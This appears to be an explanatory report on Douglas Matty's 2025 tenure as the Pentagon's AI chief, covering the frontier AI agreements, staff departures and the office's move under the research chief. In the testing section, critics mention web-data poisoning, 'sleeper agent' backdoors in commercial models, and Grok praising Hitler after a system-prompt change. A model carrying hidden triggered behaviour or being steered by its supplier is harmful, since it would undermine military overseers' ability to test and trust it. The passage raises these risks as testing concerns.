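# Douglas Matty as the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, April to December 2025

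## The Pentagon's AI office and Matty's appointment, to May 2025

Douglas Matty is a retired US Army officer and engineer who served as the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, its senior official for AI, from April to December 2025. The abbreviation CDAO refers to both the post and the office he ran. During Matty's eight months, the office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, four developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). It also lost many senior staff and dropped a level in the Pentagon hierarchy. Matty did not decide all of this, and some of it had begun before he arrived.

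### The office he took over

The CDAO grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Defense Department set up in June 2018 to move AI from development into operational use. JAIC sat under the department's chief information officer, who manages its networks and computing. It coordinated AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), and took on several large efforts of its own in predictive maintenance, disaster relief, troop health and business processes.

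On 8 December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the creation of the CDAO as JAIC's successor. The new chief was to report directly to the deputy secretary, who is the Pentagon's second-ranking official and runs it day to day. Hicks later said that she had wanted an "empowered" chief. That made sense because much of the office's work would be getting the armed services to share data and adopt common tools, and a chief who reported to the deputy secretary could ask her to overrule a service that refused.

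The new office absorbed four organisations, which DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon’s next CDAO* lists as JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the Office of the Chief Data Officer and Advana, the Pentagon's department-wide data and analytics platform. However, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer. Hicks could not change that by memo, so she "operationally aligned" the data officer with the CDAO and left the legal reporting line unchanged.

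A further memo, dated 1 February 2022 and quoted by the Congressional Research Service, set out the office's functions. The office was to lead strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI, and remove institutional barriers to their use. It was to build digital infrastructure on which other parts of the department could develop their own tools. It would also identify proven digital and AI products and spread their use, and provide digital services during a crisis. The office could sign agreements with companies as well, so it wrote policy, built systems and bought them, which is an unusual mix for the Pentagon. This lets one chief take an idea from policy to a working product, but the chief also has to staff three quite different jobs.

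Advana belongs to the building side of that work. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, has a more military purpose. US forces use it to combine intelligence, follow events on a battlefield and exercise command. Unlike both, frontier AI was not designed around a particular military task. The same model can draft a memo, write code or summarise a report.

The deputy secretary of defense established the Pentagon's AI office in February 2022, according to *Statement for the Record* (Martell, 2023), though MeriTalk puts an "unofficial launch" in January. Craig Martell, an executive from the commercial technology industry, became its first chief that April. The Washington Times (2024) reported that shortly before he left two years later, he complained to a House panel about companies pitching AI "magic" and warned that AI would not necessarily save the country from its adversaries.

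Radha Plumb, a specialist in defence acquisition, succeeded him in April 2024 and stepped down in mid-January 2025. Her principal deputy, Margie Palmieri, then ran the office for three months. DefenseScoop wrote that questions were "swirling" in that period about the office's future and who would lead it.

### Matty's career

Unlike Martell, Matty came from inside the military. He took a degree in computer engineering at West Point and spent about 30 years as an Army officer, in air defence artillery and then in operations research, the specialty that applies mathematics to decisions about forces and resources. He taught mathematics as an assistant professor, served on the staff of the commander of US forces in Iraq, and held posts at the Joint Staff and at US Cyber Command, where he was deputy director of the group that develops capabilities. He also worked in the Army office responsible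 for business transformation. The Department of War's *Douglas “Doug” Matty*, his official biography, adds a master's degree in applied mathematics with a minor in cryptography, and another in national security studies from the Army War College. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025.)

Matty had studied Pentagon bureaucracy closely before he ran an AI organisation. His doctorate, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was in engineering systems, and his thesis, *Stakeholder salience influence on bureaucratic program enterprise value creation*, is about how defence programmes work as organisations. In management theory, "stakeholder salience" means how much weight managers give to one interested party's claims over another's. In a research poster he presented as a lieutenant colonel, *Enterprise Architecture Shapes Stakeholder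 …*, Matty argued that relationships between organisations drive the course of a Defense Department programme. He hypothesised that the standing of the parties affects how much value the programme produces, and was testing this through interviews and case studies.

Matty came to AI through the Army AI Task Force. In an interview for Fox News' *Army details mission of AI task force*, he traced the task force to an October 2018 directive from the Secretary of the Army. Brigadier General Matthew Easley directed it from near the Pentagon, while Matty, then a colonel and Easley's deputy, headed its operational side at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre in Pittsburgh. Sheftick (2019), in *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward*, counted five Army officers and two Army employees in the Pittsburgh offices. They were working on software to recognise military vehicles in images, an application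 to alert helicopter crews when maintenance was due, and a tool to help the managers who assign soldiers to posts. Nine universities had formal agreements with the task force.

Some sources say Matty led the Army AI Task Force and others say he led the Army AI Integration Center, but these are the same body. *Army’s Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications* (Park, 2021), written by a captain on the center's staff, describes the center as "formerly the Army Artificial Intelligence Task Force". The official biography and DefenseScoop's report say Matty founded the center. He was there almost from the start and led the organisation around the time it changed its name, but Easley was director before him, so calling Matty the founder is fair only for the center under its later name.

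Matty succeeded Easley in a ceremony on 28 August 2020, according to Kersting in *Ep. 49*. He had by then left active duty and held the job as a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civilian workforce. According to MeriTalk, he stayed until December 2022. Under him the center led the Army's AI strategy and its implementation, ran courses with Carnegie Mellon and advised the teams planning the Army's future equipment. Park reports that the center went from a concept to a working system for one of those teams in ten months, soon enough to try it out at the Army's Project Convergence experiment in 2020.

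His comments on AI in those years were mostly practical, though he told The Washington Times (2019) that staying ahead in the field was "a national imperative". He told Sheftick that acquisition used to concentrate on the large prime contractors, and that the Army now wanted to deal with startups, small businesses and mid-sized companies too. He wanted to "push algorithms forward to the tactical edge", meaning the units doing the fighting. He also spoke of an "AI stack" that included doctrine, organisation and training along with the software.

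Little is documented about Matty's next two years or so. The official biography and MeriTalk both place him at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, but the biography calls him director of research for AI and autonomy, while MeriTalk calls him director of AI for contested logistics, which means supplying forces while an enemy attacks the supply lines. He may have held both titles at different times. The Huntsville/Madison County Chamber's *2024 Redstone Update* (2024) lists him for the university on a panel about AI and analytics, so he was there by 2024. He was also an adjunct at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the military. MeriTalk mentions private-sector work but doesn't name a company.

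### Appointment and first testimony

On Friday 18 April 2025 Palmieri, the deputy who had been running the office, emailed senior officials to tell them that Matty would take over on Monday 21 April. DefenseScoop saw the email. Palmieri welcomed having "appointed leadership" so early in the new administration, and thought that filling the post would help the department speed up and extend its use of data, analytics and AI in line with the defense secretary's priorities. She wrote that Matty had experience of delivering AI and digital tools to both troops and senior decision makers, but did not explain why the administration had picked him over anyone else. The office was no more specific in its LinkedIn announcement, which ExecutiveGov (2025) reported. It wrote that Matty would accelerate the adoption of AI, analytics and data to give the military "decision advantage" on the battlefield.

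Matty had been in the job for seventeen days when he testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee on 8 May, alongside Katie Arrington, who was performing the duties of chief information officer. The official video, Department of War's *DOD Officials Discuss IT and AI Posture With House Committee* (2025), runs for just over an hour. The summary in the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025) is mostly paraphrase, so it is a better guide to the subjects Matty covered than to his exact words.

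His opening statement described a strategy of enabling, accelerating and scaling digital capabilities through common standards, investment in infrastructure and recruitment. People were already leaving the office at the time. He promised to work with chief information officers across the department, with industry and with research organisations to produce systems that could exchange data. This differed little from the February 2022 memo. Much of what members asked about was also inherited. Don Bacon, the subcommittee's chair, asked about the future of C-JADC2, a programme for connecting sensors and commanders across the services and with allies. Matty replied that it had brought together separate sources of data and was on a successful course. He had been in the job for only seventeen days, so the credit belonged mainly to his predecessors.

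The idea most recognisably Matty's own was "AI at echelon", which means giving each level of command AI that it can use where it is, instead of a service that everyone reaches through a central hub. When Representative Crank asked how AI could work where an enemy was disrupting communications, Matty answered that the department was prioritising autonomy that would keep operating at the edge after losing contact with central nodes. This is close to what he had told Sheftick in 2019. A model that runs on equipment in the field has far less computing power than one in a data centre, so units that need to work while cut off will often have to use smaller models.

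Matty described finding uses for AI as a two-way process, in which leaders set strategy and operators reported gaps. Ro Khanna, the ranking Democrat, pressed him on cuts to federal science funding for universities such as MIT. Matty replied that balanced investment was needed across universities, federally funded research centres and industry, defending academic research without criticising the cuts.

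Representative Vindman asked at the hearing how the department would balance the speed that AI makes possible against its obligations under the law of war. Matty pointed to a responsible-AI framework of legal, ethical, technical and policy safeguards, and to cooperation through a 16-nation council on AI. In the newsletter's account, he listed these existing measures but did not say what a commander should do when a legal check takes longer than the tactical situation allows, which was Vindman's concern.

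Representative McCormick asked how the Pentagon could streamline its AI contracting to keep up with authoritarian states. Matty divided the work between his office and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon organisation that brings in commercial technology. The unit would concentrate on speed, and the CDAO would make sure the department's purchases rested on an architecture that could grow. The division was sensible on paper, but the CDAO was itself about to buy commercial technology quickly. Matty does not discuss general-purpose models or the companies that make them in Nimitz Tech's summary, and his office signed its agreement with OpenAI the following month.

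## The agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, June and July 2025

### Task Force Lima and the first pilots

Most of the thinking behind the four agreements was done before Matty took office. In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to work out how the Pentagon should use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request. The task force looked at hundreds of tasks, from planning operations to managing health records.

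The task force's conclusions were favourable but careful. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) reported that the models still invented facts, had security weaknesses and could not explain their answers, and that the methods for testing them were limited. Even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power. The task force also found that procurement rules written for hardware were poorly suited to software that needs continuous testing and updating. It recommended that the department use commercial products wherever it could and spend its own research money only where those products fell short for military tasks. It wanted frontier models licensed for use on Pentagon systems, with test and evaluation teams working inside the pilots.

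Plumb closed the task force in December 2024 and launched the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to carry out its recommendations. The cell had $100 million. According to *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024), in the trade publication Breaking Defense, $40 million would go to grants for small and non-traditional companies, and $35 million would pay for four pilots of frontier AI, two for military operations and two for office work. Another $20 million was for "sandboxes", computing environments for trying out new tools, and $5 million was for experiments with the combatant commands, which run US military operations.

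DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reported that the pilots would run in 90-day increments and that the department would buy the successful tools more widely. Plumb spent much of that briefing on reliability. She called her approach "better brakes make faster trains", meaning that the department would test a model repeatedly until it was dependable enough for a particular use.

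The office most likely brought in the companies through a call for frontier AI that it added to the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, its standing open call for AI and data products. CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area* invited companies to submit five-minute video pitches from 1 May 2025, with the first awards due that month. The office wanted general-use platforms, applications for specific missions, supporting tools such as guardrails and test software, and specialised computing. It expected to spend about $50 million on these in fiscal year 2025.

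No public document links the four agreements to this call, but the subject and dates fit. HigherGov's procurement entries for the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, *HQ08832590012* and *HQ08832590014*, also list both as competed through a "program solicitation", but don't identify which one.

If this was the solicitation, it opened ten days after Matty took over. That is very little time to design a call and find $50 million for it, so the planning almost certainly began under Plumb or Palmieri. The marketplace was older still. The notice that took effect on 1 May, which SamSearch reproduces, was already revision 9.1, and companies with a suitable product in the marketplace did not have to apply again. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025) cites a former Pentagon contracting official's account that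 the office had been considering companies other than xAI for months, which also suggests earlier planning. Matty inherited the policy and probably most of the candidates, but his office made the final awards, and he could presumably have stopped them or changed the list.

### How a prototype agreement works

All four deals are prototype other transaction agreements, which are legally binding but exempt from most federal procurement rules. The authority to make them comes from section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code, which PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4022* reproduces. It is available to the heads of the military departments, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and to any other official the defense secretary designates. The CDAO signed the four agreements under its own contracting authority, which it called its "organic acquisition authority".

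The work has to be a prototype project, but the law defines that term broadly enough to include pilots, demonstrations and proofs of concept. This matters for AI companies because their models already exist. They prototype a military use of the model, such as a system that checks supply records and drafts an order for parts.

A prototype agreement must also meet one of four conditions, which Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* sets out:

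- a company that does not usually do defence work, or a nonprofit research institute, takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or companies new to defence work;
- sources outside the federal government cover at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official decides that the circumstances justify this kind of agreement.

HigherGov's entries for OpenAI and Anthropic show that both agreements met the first condition.

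The main federal law on competition in contracting does not cover these agreements. Officials should still hold a competition as far as practicable, especially, according to the university's guidance, for any project that might lead to a production contract without a new competition.

These were "fixed amount" agreements, in which the two sides agree on a price in advance and the government does not reimburse the company's actual costs. The ceiling is the most the government can pay under the agreement, and the obligation is the amount it has legally committed so far. To spend more than the obligation, the office has to exercise an option or add work, and it can decide to do neither.

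A successful prototype can lead to a much larger purchase. Under *206.001-70 Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, part of the Pentagon's procurement regulations, officials can award a follow-on production contract without a new competition if the original solicitation and agreement provided for it. The Navy used this exception on the day of the OpenAI award, when it gave the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a sole-source contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks for civilian mariners. Above $100 million, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4022* (2023) also requires a senior official to determine in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and to notify the defence committees in Congress. The Pentagon's announcements of the four AI awards do not mention follow-on production.

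### The four awards

The Department of Defense announced its agreement with OpenAI in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), its daily list of large contracts. It announced the agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI four weeks later in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025).

| Company | Name on the agreement | Agreement number | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | 16 June 2025 |
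| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | 14 July 2025 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | 14 July 2025 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | 14 July 2025 |

AIQ Phase LLC must be xAI, although xAI does not use that name in public. The office named its four partners on 14 July, and the other three appear in the contract announcements under their own names. xAI announced a Pentagon agreement with a $200 million ceiling the same day.

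The four agreements had identical terms. Each company was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains". The work was to be done mostly in and around Washington, with an estimated completion date of July 2026. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, of which the office obligated $1,999,998, about 1%, on signing. Across all four, it obligated $7,999,992 of a possible $800 million. The obligated total was less than a quarter of the $35 million that Plumb had planned for her four pilots.

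Press coverage led with the larger figure. When OpenAI's award came out, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted it with big Pentagon technology contracts that spread their value over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. OpenAI's award did have a short schedule, but its guaranteed share was also small, at 1%. A month later, Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* was more cautious, noting that spending would reach $800 million only if the office exercised every option.

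The rest may have been less firm than even "option" suggests. HigherGov, which compiles federal procurement data, lists the total potential value of Anthropic's agreement as $1,999,998. If the database is complete, the other $198 million was for possible work that the two sides had yet to define and price.

The sources also disagree about how long the agreements lasted. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and HigherGov gives an end date of 14 July 2027, a year later than the date in the Pentagon's announcement. OpenAI's agreement was originally for one year and was later extended.

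### What the office wanted and what the companies offered

CDAO (2025) presented the awards as a way to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools. In Breaking Defense's example, a chatbot can suggest an itinerary, while an agent can also book the hotel. The office did not say which military tasks it would start with.

The Pentagon gave its staff access to chatbots mainly by means other than these agreements. According to the same release, headquarters and combatant commands could already use commercial models through an Army service, and other users could use models built into Advana and Maven. Under the agreements, the companies' engineers were supposed to work on harder problems and learn what the military needed as they did.

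In the release, Matty said that AI was "transforming the Department’s ability to support our warfighters", and that bringing commercial products into "an integrated capabilities approach" would speed up its use in combat tasks, intelligence and business systems. This emphasis on integration is consistent with his May testimony about common standards and an architecture that could grow. He did not explain why the office had chosen these four companies or how it would judge their prototypes. Task Force Lima had already recommended what the release called a "commercial-first approach", under a different name.

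The companies described rather different projects. OpenAI (2025) wrote mainly about administration: helping service members and their families get health care, making data on programmes and purchases easier to examine, and supporting cyber defence. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. OpenAI's account is narrower than the "warfighting" work in the Pentagon's announcement, although planning and logistics could count as warfighting without involving a weapon. Company limits on military use later became central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

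Anthropic planned to work with the department to identify the most useful applications, then build working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning that it would train its models further on the military's own data. It also offered to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Its Claude models were already running on classified networks through Palantir, so it had a head start on getting a model approved for secret data.

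Google offered mostly infrastructure. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) lists the company's specialised AI chips, its Agentspace product for building agents and its data centres across the continental United States. Kelly wrote only that the department "may deploy" them.

xAI (2025) used the award to launch a range of products for government, built on its Grok 4 model. It promised custom models for national security, engineers with security clearances, and versions for classified networks "soon". These were offers to government customers in general, and the company gave no details of what it would do for the CDAO.

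### The argument over testing

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made the most detailed case against the awards, in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The military has long required someone other than the supplier to check the supplier's claims about safety-critical systems. Khlaaf argued that these independent assessments usually take much longer than the office had spent on the awards. Based on public evaluation results, she thought the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual standard for defence systems. She also considered commercial models a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes. She pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office.

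DefenseScoop asked the CDAO what it had done to check the models before signing. A defence official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" as part of prototyping, was applying risk management throughout, and would make sure any deployment complied with security policies and executive orders. The official would not answer follow-up questions.

The reply implies that testing can come after the award. This is reasonable for a prototype, since part of its purpose is to find out whether the system works, and Task Force Lima had recommended including testers in pilot projects. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental projects might not need a full assessment. She did not think these projects were among them, because the office had said they would address critical national security challenges.

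Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of JAIC, was happy for officials to "play around" with a model, but thought they needed real confidence in it before using it for operational work such as intelligence analysis or war plans. In his view, that confidence would have to come from both the companies' internal results and the government's own tests. He was puzzled that the official had not simply said the office would work with the companies on testing.

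Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. With the weights, the government could examine a model far more closely than it can by sending it questions. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It pointed to its "rigorous safety testing", an international certification and good results on public leaderboards for resisting manipulation and avoiding false statements. The certification covers how a company manages AI, and neither it nor a leaderboard result shows that a model is fit for a particular military job. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not answer DefenseScoop's questions.

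Some of Khlaaf's objections apply even to a small trial. If a company fine-tunes a model on sensitive military data, unauthorised people may be able to recover some of it from the model's answers. Anthropic planned to fine-tune on Pentagon data, so this was a practical concern, although strict control over who could use the prototype would reduce the risk. Khlaaf also warned that someone could plant false material in the web data that models learn from, or that a commercial model might contain a "sleeper agent", hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Either would do less harm in a prototype with no access to live systems, but the office had not said what access its prototypes would have.

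Her other main worry was that small errors in routine administrative work could build up and end up in intelligence or decisions about force, and that people could die as a result. This worry concerns use after the prototype stage, and it is more serious with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent can act on a mistake before anyone reads it.

Poor public information made the agreements hard to judge. DefenseScoop described them as indefinite-delivery contracts, a different arrangement in which an agency places orders as needs arise. In September it wrote that no public contracting records had appeared online, although the Pentagon had published the agreement numbers and initial sums in June and July. As critics said, the office had not published the tasks, the tests or the standard for success.

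### xAI and Grok

xAI's award drew the most political criticism. After an update on 7 July 2025, its Grok chatbot praised Adolf Hitler in some of its answers, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025), and the Pentagon announced the company's agreement a week later. Khlaaf attributed the episode to a change that xAI's own staff had made to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. She took it as evidence that a supplier, or an adversary, could push a model towards a chosen view and so gain too much control over military systems. The public chatbot's behaviour doesn't prove that a government version would do the same. It does show that a supplier can change a model's behaviour overnight, so a test is of little use if the company can alter the instructions afterwards without the Pentagon's approval.

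Warren questioned xAI's award in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 10 September. She argued that Grok produced misinformation and lacked the usual safety filters. She also raised concerns about Elon Musk, xAI's owner, who had worked in the White House as a special government employee and had access to sensitive contracting and personnel data. She cited a former contracting official who said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere". Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was in government, what xAI would do, and who would answer for any failures. She requested replies by 24 September.

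There was little evidence that the Pentagon had favoured xAI, but the suspicion was understandable. Musk had led the administration's drive to cut federal contracts, and his own company was now winning one, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. But he had fallen out with President Trump in June, and Trump had threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts, so his influence may have been much weaker by July. xAI also received the same terms as its three competitors. That doesn't explain how it joined the list so late. The Pentagon could have cleared this up by publishing how it chose the companies.

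Warren did not write to Hegseth about the other three companies. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed new safeguards because their models might soon be able to help someone make biological or chemical weapons, while xAI had not mentioned any.

Warren also feared that the government would find it hard to change suppliers later, because she had seen nothing to stop Musk from using data gathered under the contract for other purposes, including against competitors. With $2 million committed to each of four companies, the Pentagon depended little on xAI in 2025, but the risk would grow if the Pentagon moved to a production contract without a new competition. When DefenseScoop asked about the letter, a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department responds to members of Congress directly.

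## Staff losses, the move under the research chief, and Matty's exit, May to December 2025

The office was losing senior staff while it awarded the four agreements. Its organisation chart for 13 February 2025, two months before Matty started, shows deputy chiefs for policy, for scaled capabilities, and for acquisition and assurance (CDAO, 2025). It also shows a chief technology officer, a chief product officer, and directors for command-and-control software and the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell.

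### Who left, and when

In the week of Matty's first testimony, DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* named five leaders who had recently gone:

- Garrett Berntsen, deputy for mission analytics;
- Bonnie Evangelista, acting deputy for acquisition and assurance;
- Jock Padgett, deputy for command-and-control software;
- Matt Strohmeyer, who led the Global Information Dominance Experiments;
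- Jennifer Hay, director of the Defense Digital Service, whose team was leaving with her.

The office had not publicly named anyone to replace them, or to fill the posts of algorithmic warfare chief and Advana lead. One official told DefenseScoop that the organisation was "clearly in crisis". The outlet's sources said people had left or given notice both before and after Matty arrived, but its report doesn't date most of the departures.

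The Defense Digital Service resignations came before Matty's tenure. The service, founded in 2015, brought Silicon Valley engineers' methods to urgent military problems such as the evacuation of Afghanistan and the delivery of aid to Ukraine. On 15 April, six days before Matty took over, WLS-AM (2025) relayed a Politico report that the 14-person team was resigning and that the service would close at the end of the month. Eleven of the 14 had accepted the government's deferred resignation offer and two more planned to leave, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Innovation Unit Collapses as Staff Resigns Due to DOGE*.

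DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that Musk led until May 2025. Hay said her team had stayed as long as it did because it expected DOGE to ask for its help, but DOGE had mostly ignored it. The service already had trouble with infighting and hiring freezes, but TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* reports that its staff told Politico they would not have left without DOGE. A Pentagon spokesperson suggested that the CDAO would absorb the service's work. The service was already part of the CDAO, so this meant more work for the remaining staff.

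Evangelista's departure was also awkward, because she had helped found the Tradewinds marketplace and left at about the time the office was most likely using it to find its four frontier AI companies. She later returned to the Defense Department. Vincent (2026), in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*, reports that by June 2026 she was working in the Pentagon's special operations policy office, and by October she was leading procurement for its new drone programme.

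Most published numbers cover the whole department. In February 2025, Hegseth ordered a 5% to 8% cut in its civilian workforce. The department approved about 22,000 employees for the first round of deferred resignations and ran a second round of its own from 7 to 14 April. By January 2026 it had 695,248 civilian employees, 10.7% fewer than in December 2024, according to Government Accountability Office figures in DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE’s downsizing impacts at DOD*. People who accepted the offer usually spent five to nine months on paid leave, so someone who left a team in spring could stay on the payroll until winter.

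The CDAO would not tell DefenseScoop how many of its staff had accepted the resignation offers. Both application rounds closed before Matty's first day, so the way he ran the office could not have affected who applied, although he might have persuaded some applicants to stay. He had more influence over people who left by choice later in the year, but no source gives their number.

The closure of the chief technology officer's directorate became public in the summer, when DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* reported it from budget documents for fiscal year 2026. The documents stated that the post "no longer exists or manages resources". The directorate had received more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024, but closing it may not have saved that much, because the office may have moved the projects and their budgets elsewhere. A CDAO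 official declined to explain where the money, staff and duties had gone, but argued that the closure had "minimal mission impact" because every directorate had its own technical staff.

The directorate was already gone from the office's website when MeriTalk checked. The office described the closure as an efficiency it had identified itself, as part of the wider Pentagon cuts. Matty was in charge when the closure became public, so he bears more responsibility for it than for the resignations, but the documents don't show who made the decision.

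Palmieri followed in August. She had been principal deputy since 2022, so few people knew more about how the office worked. DefenseScoop's *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub* reported her plans and added that the new leadership had not yet publicly set out its vision.

### What the cuts did to Advana

The best evidence that the staff losses did practical damage comes from Advana, which the Pentagon comptroller launched in 2021 as an accounting tool. By 2023 it had more than 72,000 users, far more than its designers had planned for. In June 2024, under Plumb, the office paused development to rebuild the system. It then planned a ten-year contract worth up to $15 billion to bring in more suppliers alongside Booz Allen Hamilton, which maintained the platform.

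According to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025), the office lost two of its top architects and supporting staff, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". This could mean the whole CDAO, but more likely means the Advana team, because the article later discusses why losing "a few staffers" had such a large effect. One defence official also described an 80% cut in contractors. Upgrades slipped repeatedly, and in July the Pentagon put the $15 billion contract on hold.

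Defense One wrote that the Pentagon can't use a data platform as soon as it buys one, because staff have to check the security of the software and of each source of data, which can take months. Staff also have to know which of the department's many offices holds the data they need. Current and former officials said that officers and commanders were starting to hold on to their data instead of putting it into a central repository. The officials worried that people would go back to making simple requests by phone and email, and some said this was already happening in isolated cases.

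A person familiar with the contracts attributed the contractor reductions to normal turnover, and a defence official called claims of dysfunction "unfounded". Advana was already in difficulty before the cuts, which is why Plumb's office had paused it. But the plan to fix it depended on people who understood the system, and many of them had left.

### The August memo

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg moved the whole office under Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, with immediate effect. Matty, who had reported directly to Feinberg, now reported to him through Michael. DefenseScoop obtained the memo and quoted it in *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* as giving Michael's organisation "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO.

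Feinberg said he wanted to put AI strategy, development and implementation under one official so new tools would arrive sooner, and to connect research and engineering more closely with operational use. He also wanted to settle who would run and pay for the department's large AI platforms in the long term, and to simplify management while preserving the duties Congress had given the office.

The memo set three deadlines for Michael:

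| Task | Time allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|
| A Defense Department AI strategy with measurable outcomes and named people responsible for its projects | 60 days | 13 October 2025 |
| Updates to the directive that serves as the CDAO's charter | 120 days or three months (reports differ) | 12 December or mid-November 2025 |
| A plan for who should run Advana and Maven Smart System, at what cost and with what legal authority | 120 days | 12 December 2025 |

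DefenseScoop gives a deadline of 120 days for the charter, while Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* gives three months. Both outlets worked from the memo, so one probably misread it. Either deadline fell before Matty left.

The memo's division of labour mattered as much as the new reporting line. Hicks's February 2022 memo had put the CDAO in charge of the department's AI strategy. Feinberg gave that job to Michael and told the CDAO to support him with data, cost estimates and information about its workforce. Michael would also brief Feinberg each month on progress. Matty still ran the office, but he no longer led work on the department's AI strategy or the future of his two largest platforms.

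Hegseth signed the strategy on 12 January 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. That was three months after the deadline, though Michael may have delivered a draft earlier. The department later split Advana, by then renamed the War Data Platform, into three programmes.

### Was it a demotion?

The move placed the office one level lower in the Pentagon hierarchy, and the Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion". Officials who defended the move did not dispute the lower rank. The disagreement was over whether it would slow the adoption of AI.

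Shanahan, the first head of JAIC, told Breaking Defense that taking an office away from the deputy secretary signals to the armed forces that "This isn't a priority", whatever the intention. He thought the move would have made more sense once AI was in wide use across the department. He also noted that the memo did not mention the office's links with the combatant commands, which had tested and deployed its software. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, thought the outcome would depend on whether the services were already adopting AI fast enough to manage without a powerful central office, and he doubted that they were.

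In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued at greater length that the move would lead the military to see AI as a research project. They also argued that the office's tools and policies would have to pass through the slow administrative and budget process that had held back adoption before. The Pentagon had made the CDAO the equal of the research office in 2021 to get stalled prototypes into use. Plumb, Matty's predecessor, was defending an office she had run, and the article is not independent of what Horowitz told Breaking Defense.

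Plumb and Horowitz's main example was C-JADC2, the programme for connecting sensors and commanders. Under the CDAO, it reached a first working version in eighteen months and global deployment six months later. This shows that the office could deliver under the old arrangement, but they credit the close work between troops, engineers and senior leaders, some of which could continue under Michael. They also complained that the Pentagon was stuck in "experimentation mode" in its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had signed both while it still reported to Feinberg, so direct access to the deputy secretary had not solved that problem.

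The department replied that the move would "not create additional review layers or bureaucratic processes". This was a promise about how Michael would run things, which nobody could check in August. A 20 August statement from CDAO (2025) largely repeated the memo's language about becoming an "AI-first" enterprise.

People inside the department were more divided over the move than the public argument suggests. Some officials told Defense One they were cautiously optimistic, because an under secretary's attention might bring back the staff that Advana had lost. Another feared that the move would separate data work from AI work, and a former senior official worried that tools close to deployment would turn into a "science project". An unnamed former official told Breaking Defense that it would be good if AI was becoming a normal part of the department's business, but that putting it under research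 seemed at odds with the need to deploy it quickly.

The Congressional Research Service compared the CDAO with the Defense Innovation Unit, which also brings commercial technology into the military and once reported to the research and engineering chief. Senior defence officials reportedly said this arrangement "impeded its influence". In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, Congress required the unit's director to report directly to the defence secretary, and the research service suggested that Congress might consider the same for the CDAO.

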